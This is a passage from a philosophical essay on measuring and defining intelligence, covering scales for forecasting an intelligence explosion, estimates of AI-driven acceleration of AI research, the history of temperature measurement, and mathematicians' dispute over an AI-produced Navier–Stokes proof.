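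Thorstad is clearly right that Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's main example is that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer and the average person "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Nobody has specified the unit in which the difference between Turing and an average person is small.

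Finally, Thorstad says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This standard applies fully to the claim that machines will soon be thousands of times more intelligent than people. It applies less to the claim that they will soon beat people at every intellectual activity, which doesn't include a growth rate. A defender can retreat to the second claim, but then has to give up the "thousands of times" figure.

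### Ten times the effective compute

Several published figures for the pace of AI use different units. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same job to about a third. Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to ten.

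The unit is a calculation, adjusted for how much more a calculation achieves with today's algorithms than with those of an earlier year. "Twice as much" has a clear meaning for the first two factors, because anyone can count calculations and dollars. For the third, its meaning depends on the task. Researchers can measure how much computation a program needs today to match a 2012 program at labelling photographs, but the saving might differ for translation or mathematics. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of a sixfold gain a year across modern benchmarks, which would make the product 22.5.

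Ten times the effective compute can run about ten times as many copies of the same model, but the next model won't necessarily be ten times as capable. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If each equal step in capability takes a fixed multiple of the previous compute, capability will grow linearly. If capability is proportional to compute, it will grow exponentially. They say nobody can give a definitive answer, and one reason is that the two possibilities differ only once someone has chosen a unit of capability. Until then, the same models could fit both descriptions, as in the first two rows of the table.

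### Twice as fast as before

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true multiple could be from 1.3 to 3. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on this version have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The online reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the public index.

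Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives the example of an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. "Twice as fast" is meaningful on such an index, even though "twice as capable" isn't. If Anthropic tripled every score and then added 1,000, the yearly gain would still double, from 45 points to 90.

The doubling depends on a point near the top of the scale representing as much improvement as a point lower down. The index's formula assumes this, but the assumption could be wrong, and on a scale that compressed the top scores the pace might not have changed at all. METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also varies with the choice of models, rising from about 1.7 to 1.9 when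 METR includes Anthropic's recent unreleased models, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR also says that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. This claim depends on a scale, even though it is stated only in years. The earlier two years took the models from one level to a second, and the latest year took them from the second to a third, so whether the two gains are equal depends on the scale used to measure them.

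Comparing how long the same progress takes with and without AI would avoid this problem. For example, someone might claim that without help from AI, Anthropic would have taken two years to build the model that it built in one. Whether that is true doesn't depend on the scale, because both times are for the same model. METR comes close to such a claim when it attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Taken at face value, that means the company would otherwise have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice, so the progress it made in a year would have taken 20 months. But nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, and METR says the 80 percent is very uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

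Other measures of the speed-up give very different numbers. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. In a July note, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Researchers also do other work. If coding used to take half their time, and the code is as good as before, a standard economic formula implies that research output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Twice as many lines of code has a clear meaning, but it isn't twice as much research, and it is hard to say what has doubled when an employee feels twice as productive.

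We can't infer from two years of progress in one year that the same amount of progress will next take six months. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example applies here too, because one speed-up over one year isn't enough to show how long the acceleration will last. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human help, less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about that.

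### Twenty-six percent of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the work of developing AI is done by AI. The company estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. Claude "led" work rated AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI collaborates with people, and none had reached AL5.

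The levels only give an order, so AL4 isn't twice AL2. But the headline figure is a percentage of the work, which has a true zero, so 26 percent is twice 13 percent. The result still depends on how Anthropic divides up the work. A thousand routine fixes might count for more than one important idea if the company counts tasks, and for less if it measures their value. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

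A percentage can't explode, and 26 percent can double only once before it passes the halfway mark and runs out of room. Its effect on speed could explode, however. Suppose that the work Claude leads took no time at all and that everything else took as long as before. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. With 90 percent of the work it would go ten times as fast, and with 99 percent a hundred times. This is the same formula that Hutter used to stretch the chess scale, and also the arithmetic of Thorstad's bottleneck. Going from 90 to 99 percent looks like a small step on one scale and a tenfold increase on the other, and both describe the laboratory correctly. (The real effect would differ, since supervision takes time and AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead.)

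### Claims that don't depend on the scale

Some claims about an explosion remain true or false however we stretch the scale, as long as we keep the order the same. Others need more than an order:

| Claim | What the scale must have |
|---|---|
| Machines will outdo every person at everything on a list by 2030 | An order on each task |
| No machine built by this method will ever overtake a certain rival | An order |
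| This model would have taken twice as long to build without AI | No scale, only time |
| Each improvement is bigger than the last | Equal steps |
| Progress is twice as fast as it was two years ago | Equal steps |
| Each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer | Equal steps and a true zero |
| Intelligence will increase a millionfold | Equal steps and a true zero |

Kurzweil's millionfold increase and the usual version of the proportionality thesis are at the bottom of the table. Exponential and hyperbolic curves of intelligence belong there too, since a different scale can turn either into a straight line. But changing the scale can't change when a machine overtakes a rival, or whether it does. If a series of machines would overtake every rival anyone could name within four years, it would do so on any scale.

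The claim depends more on time than on the shape of the curve. The economist Robin Hanson told Chalmers that rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce far greater intelligence anyway, so an explosion was nothing special. Chalmers replied that three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years. People predicting an intelligence explosion can therefore choose two milestones and forecast the time between them. For example, they could predict that less than a year will pass between the first machine that does research as well as a good professional and the first that outdoes 30,000 experts working together for ten years. Testing this would be difficult, but people who disagreed completely about how to measure intelligence could still agree on how many months it took.

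## Whether the word "intelligence" would change its meaning

Two forecasters could agree on how many months separated two machines and still disagree about whether to call what the second one has "intelligence". Their disagreement might be about the machine or only about the word. When astronomers learned in the twentieth century that the Sun runs on nuclear fusion, the meaning of "the Sun" didn't change. "Computer" used to mean a person who did calculations and came to mean a machine, without any new discovery about those people.

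Other cases are harder to sort. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because the law made dealers pay to have fish oil inspected. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that the oil was fish oil. Hardly anyone would agree with the jury now. One theory of meaning supports saying that people discovered that whales had never been fish, and another supports saying that they stopped using "fish" for everything that swims in the sea.

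### Water, jade and submarines

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that a word like "water" picks out an underlying kind of stuff. People in 1750 knew nothing about hydrogen, but they used "water" to mean the stuff in their rivers, whatever it was. When chemists worked out that it was H₂O, they learned what water had been all along. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different composition. He argued that an English visitor who called this liquid water would be mistaken, even in 1750, when nobody could have detected the mistake.

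If "intelligence" works like this, it refers to whatever produces human thinking, which science may one day describe in surprising terms. A mind far beyond ours would be intelligent if it had more of the same thing, and the word would keep its meaning. But a machine that solved every problem by an entirely different process might be to intelligence what XYZ is to water, and so not be intelligent at all. That is hard to accept if the machine can, for example, find a cure for a disease. We can avoid this conclusion by defining intelligence more abstractly, just as "wing" applies to both birds and aeroplanes, but we would then have to choose how abstract to make the definition, and we couldn't settle that by studying brains.

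The word "intelligence" may also not refer to a single natural kind. In the nineteenth century, chemists discovered that "jade" covered two different minerals, and jewellers went on calling both jade. Oldenburg and colleagues note that pluralists about intelligence see the general factor in a similar way, as a useful construct that may not correspond to any natural kind.

On the other theory, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein, the way people use a word determines its meaning. Past use doesn't settle every new case, so people sometimes have to decide. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and no amount of research on submarines would show that they are wrong. On this theory there may be no fact yet about whether "intelligence" covers a mind that does things people have no concept of. People would have to stretch the word or find another. (If Deutsch is right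 that superhuman minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, the question never comes up.)

Such decisions can have financial consequences, as they did for the whale oil dealer. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied the arrival of AGI to $100 billion in profits. At the time, their agreement kept Microsoft from benefiting from any AGI that OpenAI built. Fletcher and Khan suspect that a threshold like this gives companies an incentive to postpone announcing AGI and to keep the definition vague.

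We can't apply either theory to intelligence with much confidence until we have seen what happens to a scientific concept when people extend it far beyond its original range.

### Frozen mercury and shrinking clay

The physicist Percy Bridgman had to do that in his laboratory at Harvard, where he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him and every existing gauge broke down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he had to invent a succession of new gauges to measure the pressures he had reached. He concluded in 1927 that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations" for measuring something. Strictly, then, length measured with a ruler and the distance to a star are two different concepts. He allowed such concepts to share a name if their methods of measurement gave the same results wherever both could be used.

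Most philosophers now consider this view too extreme, but one of Bridgman's warnings applies well to intelligence. He thought that because numbers go on for ever, people assume that whatever they have attached numbers to does too. Bostrom's imaginary AI with an IQ of 6,455 is a good example.

Temperature is a better-documented case. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells its story in *Inventing Temperature*, and NYU course notes of the same title summarise the chapter on extreme heat and cold. In the 1730s or early 1740s Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F in Siberia. He wrote that his thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be deceived, but the mercury in it had frozen. Thomas Hutchins found mercury's freezing point in 1781–82 by putting a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury. The mercury outside froze first, so the thermometer still worked and read −40°.

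That result assumed that mercury shrinks evenly all the way down to its freezing point, which nobody could check with mercury. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point as −40.5°C with a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a junction of two metals. He had first compared the thermocouple with an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers all gave readings within half a degree of his result. None of these instruments was certain on its own, but air, alcohol and electric currents have little in common, so it would have been an unlikely coincidence for them to agree if all of them were wrong.

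The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the high temperatures of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. To connect his scale to Fahrenheit's, he used the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that one of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's. By that conversion, cast iron would melt at nearly 18,000°F, but it actually melts at about 2,100 to 2,200°F. He even got the order of some melting points wrong, placing silver's above copper's.

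Chang points out that each of the rival methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that their results agreed with each other. Most put the melting point of silver between 1,700 and 2,200°F, compared with Wedgwood's 4,717°F and the modern value of 1,763°F.

Chang gives two requirements for extending a scale. The new method has to agree with the old one where their ranges overlap, and it has to fit whatever people already know about the new range. Epoch AI links easy and hard benchmarks through models that have taken both, much as Wedgwood linked mercury to clay through silver. In both cases, the result depends on whether the middle link behaves evenly. The bits of C-test ONE rank models in roughly the same order as Epoch's index, which goes some way toward meeting the first requirement. A scale would fail the second requirement if it gave a machine a lower score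 than another machine that does worse at everything, as Wedgwood's scale failed with silver and copper.

Bridgman's view implies that the concept of temperature split into several along the way. Chang argues instead that people extended its meaning before they could measure anything. The method of measurement is only one part of how people use a concept. Wedgwood and his critics already assumed that a kiln has a temperature in the ordinary sense, and without that assumption they would have had nothing to argue about.

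In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound extended the concept of temperature further by putting the atomic nuclei in a crystal into a state with a negative absolute temperature. Such a system gives up heat to anything at an ordinary temperature, so it counts as hotter than molten iron even though its temperature is below zero. Physicists gave up the idea that a higher number always means hotter, but they kept the idea that heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, and they still call the quantity temperature. "Intelligence" could survive a similar revision if people found a way to tell which of two systems is more intelligent, as heat flow shows which of two objects is hotter.

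### Where the comparison fails

Researchers do not yet have a theory that settles which measure of intelligence to use when two disagree. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree in between. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that scientists now choose between them by appealing to theory, because the theory of ideal gases relates a gas's behaviour to absolute temperature in a simple way. The closest thing to such a theory for minds is Legg and Hutter's, but its ranking of minds depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine.

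Heat flow also puts things in a single order. If one body warms a second and the second warms a third, the first will warm the third. Contests between minds don't always produce such an order. For example, the Go program that beat KataGo would lose to ordinary amateurs, whom KataGo would beat.

I think the most serious difference is that developers train their models on problems like those in published tests, whereas publishing a table of shrinkage doesn't change how clay shrinks. Agreement between AI tests is therefore weaker evidence than Pouillet's.

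People also have a personal stake in the result, which they don't have in the melting point of brass. They may change how they use "intelligent" because they have learned something, or because they don't want the word to apply to machines as well as people.

### Turing's prediction and Minsky's horizon

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He predicted that by the end of the century educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

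Turing's prediction that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted could come true through a change in the word's meaning or a change in what people believe. Nobody contradicts a person who says that a laptop has plenty of memory, but that is because "memory" acquired a new sense, not because people concluded that laptops remember things as they do. Turing expected the change for "thinking" too early. Developers now routinely describe their models as thinking before they answer, but anyone who says in public that a model really thinks should still expect an argument.

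Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought the word "intelligence" marks "the momentary horizon of our ignorance". He had written in 1961 that it means little more than the performances we respect but don't understand, and compared it to "depth" in mathematics, since a theorem tends to look trivial once someone really understands its proof. On this view, something stops seeming intelligent once programmers work out how to do it, but the word keeps its meaning, just as "horizon" means the same thing to a sailor every day although it picks out different water.

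If Minsky is right, a mind far beyond ours would have the strongest claim to be called intelligent, because we would never understand how it did anything. But today's language models are a problem for his view, because nobody, including their developers, fully understands how they work, yet many people still refuse to call them intelligent.

Critics of AI have a reputation for no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, but they sometimes have a good reason. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing but play chess. Someone who then stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence had learned that a machine can excel at chess without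 general intelligence, and was still applying the same standard, that an intelligent mind should be good at many things. Fletcher and Khan similarly observe that search engines have recalled more than any person for at least a decade without anyone calling them AGI.

This defence gets weaker as machines become capable of a wider range of tasks. It works for critics who were unimpressed by a chess computer, but anyone unimpressed by a system that proves theorems, writes software and passes medical exams needs another reason, preferably one they gave before the system existed.

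### Experiments on what counts as human

In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported five studies, with 5,111 participants in all, on whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they drew up a list of 20 attributes. Ten, such as logic, language and memory, were shared with AI, and ten, such as humour, morality and love, were distinctively human. A survey of 200 people confirmed that the public divided them the same way. About 800 others then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

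Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. In a later experiment, merely mentioning advances in AI had the same effect. Santoro and Monin had also expected participants to rate the attributes that humans share with AI, such as reasoning, as less essential, but they stress that this did not happen. The studies also predate ChatGPT, so the participants knew much less about such machines than people do now.

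Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, got the result that Santoro and Monin had looked for and missed. They ran three experiments with 920 participants. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT have a high level of agency, meaning the ability to think and act, 80 read that robots are still in their infancy, and 80 read nothing. They then placed seven abilities, such as planning and communication, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans):

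| What they read | Average rating | Difference from the high-agency group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have high agency | 4.65 | – |
| Nothing | 5.01 | 0.46 |
| Robots have low agency | 5.20 | 0.59 |

These are moderate effects. A difference of 0.59 means the average person in the high-agency group gave a lower rating than about 72 percent of the low-agency group. The second experiment, with 350 people, found a difference of about 0.48.

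The two sets of results may not conflict, because the researchers asked different questions. Santoro and Monin asked how essential logic is to being human. Xu and colleagues used a scale that ran from robots to humans, so someone who had just read that robots plan well could choose an answer nearer the robot end without thinking that planning matters any less to people. Even the high-agency group stayed on the human side of the scale's midpoint of 4.

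Exposure to AI can also affect how people judge individual works. In an experiment described in *Moving the Goal Posts*, people rating a human-made sculpture gave more weight to criteria that apply less well to AI if they had first rated a sculpture made by AI. Discussions in online art forums shifted in the same direction after ChatGPT was released.

People may react differently to a machine far above our level than to one roughly on it. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* reports that watching a robot that seemed to have emotions made participants see other people as less human. When the researchers gave the robot superhuman abilities, the effect reversed. But those abilities were things like X-ray vision, so we can only guess whether superhuman intelligence would have the same effect.

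These experiments are all about the concept of a human being or of good art. None asked participants what "intelligent" means or whether a particular machine is intelligent. They make it plausible that people adjust their standards in response to machines, but someone could decide that love matters more than logic and still call logical machines intelligent.

### Mathematicians after Navier–Stokes

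Mathematics is a current example of a field whose experts have to say what they value. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It was one of the seven Millennium Problems, which many mathematicians regard as the hardest open questions in the subject. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* notes that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians normally provide. Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight.

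They also explain that the proxy used to work because nobody could solve a famous problem without having new ideas and being able to pass them on. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas and eventually put them into textbooks. IQ tests have the same problem when given to machines.

A cynic will say that the medallists moved the standard as soon as a machine met it, and the timing makes that charge harder to dismiss. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is what matters. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he objects that universities have spent decades rewarding output. Departments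 count papers and citations, and he finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at producing output.

However, there is solid evidence that mathematicians valued understanding before the dispute over Navier–Stokes. In 1976, many were unhappy with the first proof of the four-colour theorem because a computer had checked a huge number of cases and nobody learned why the theorem was true. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) cites an essay that William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, published in 1994, when no machine threatened his job. Thurston thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, rather than how they prove theorems. In June, three months before the dispute, *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) called human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

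*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), written by a Fields medallist, gives the most convincing account. Gowers says mathematicians have always differed over whether they mainly want to solve problems, with understanding as the means, or the reverse. He described this range of attitudes 25 years ago, and he worries that the letter implies a large share of mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

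If Gowers is right, the medallists gave priority to one of two old standards rather than inventing a new one. Mathematicians rarely had to choose between the two, because the people who solved the great problems usually understood the solutions. Now they have to choose, much as the jury did once the two ways of classifying whales gave different answers. The theory that use determines meaning fits this better than the theory that there was always a single right answer.

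The meaning of "understanding" may turn out to be just as changeable. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has changed repeatedly. The proof classifying the finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they haven't digested. He adds that if famous problems turn out to be fairly easy for machines, that is a discovery about the problems. He has a point, and Deep Blue's success was the same kind of discovery about chess.

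The statement's complaint is about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't deny that the machines are intelligent. Part of the complaint would remain however much the machines improved, because its authors also want human mathematicians to keep passing ideas from one to the next. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares getting a proof from AI to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

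If a machine explained its proofs well, it would become clear which part matters more to them. Doğan sees no reason to assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stop there. If AI systems produce explanations that people can teach from, they will have helped achieve the goal the medallists named in September. Anyone who then proposes a different goal will find it harder to claim that it was the real goal all along.
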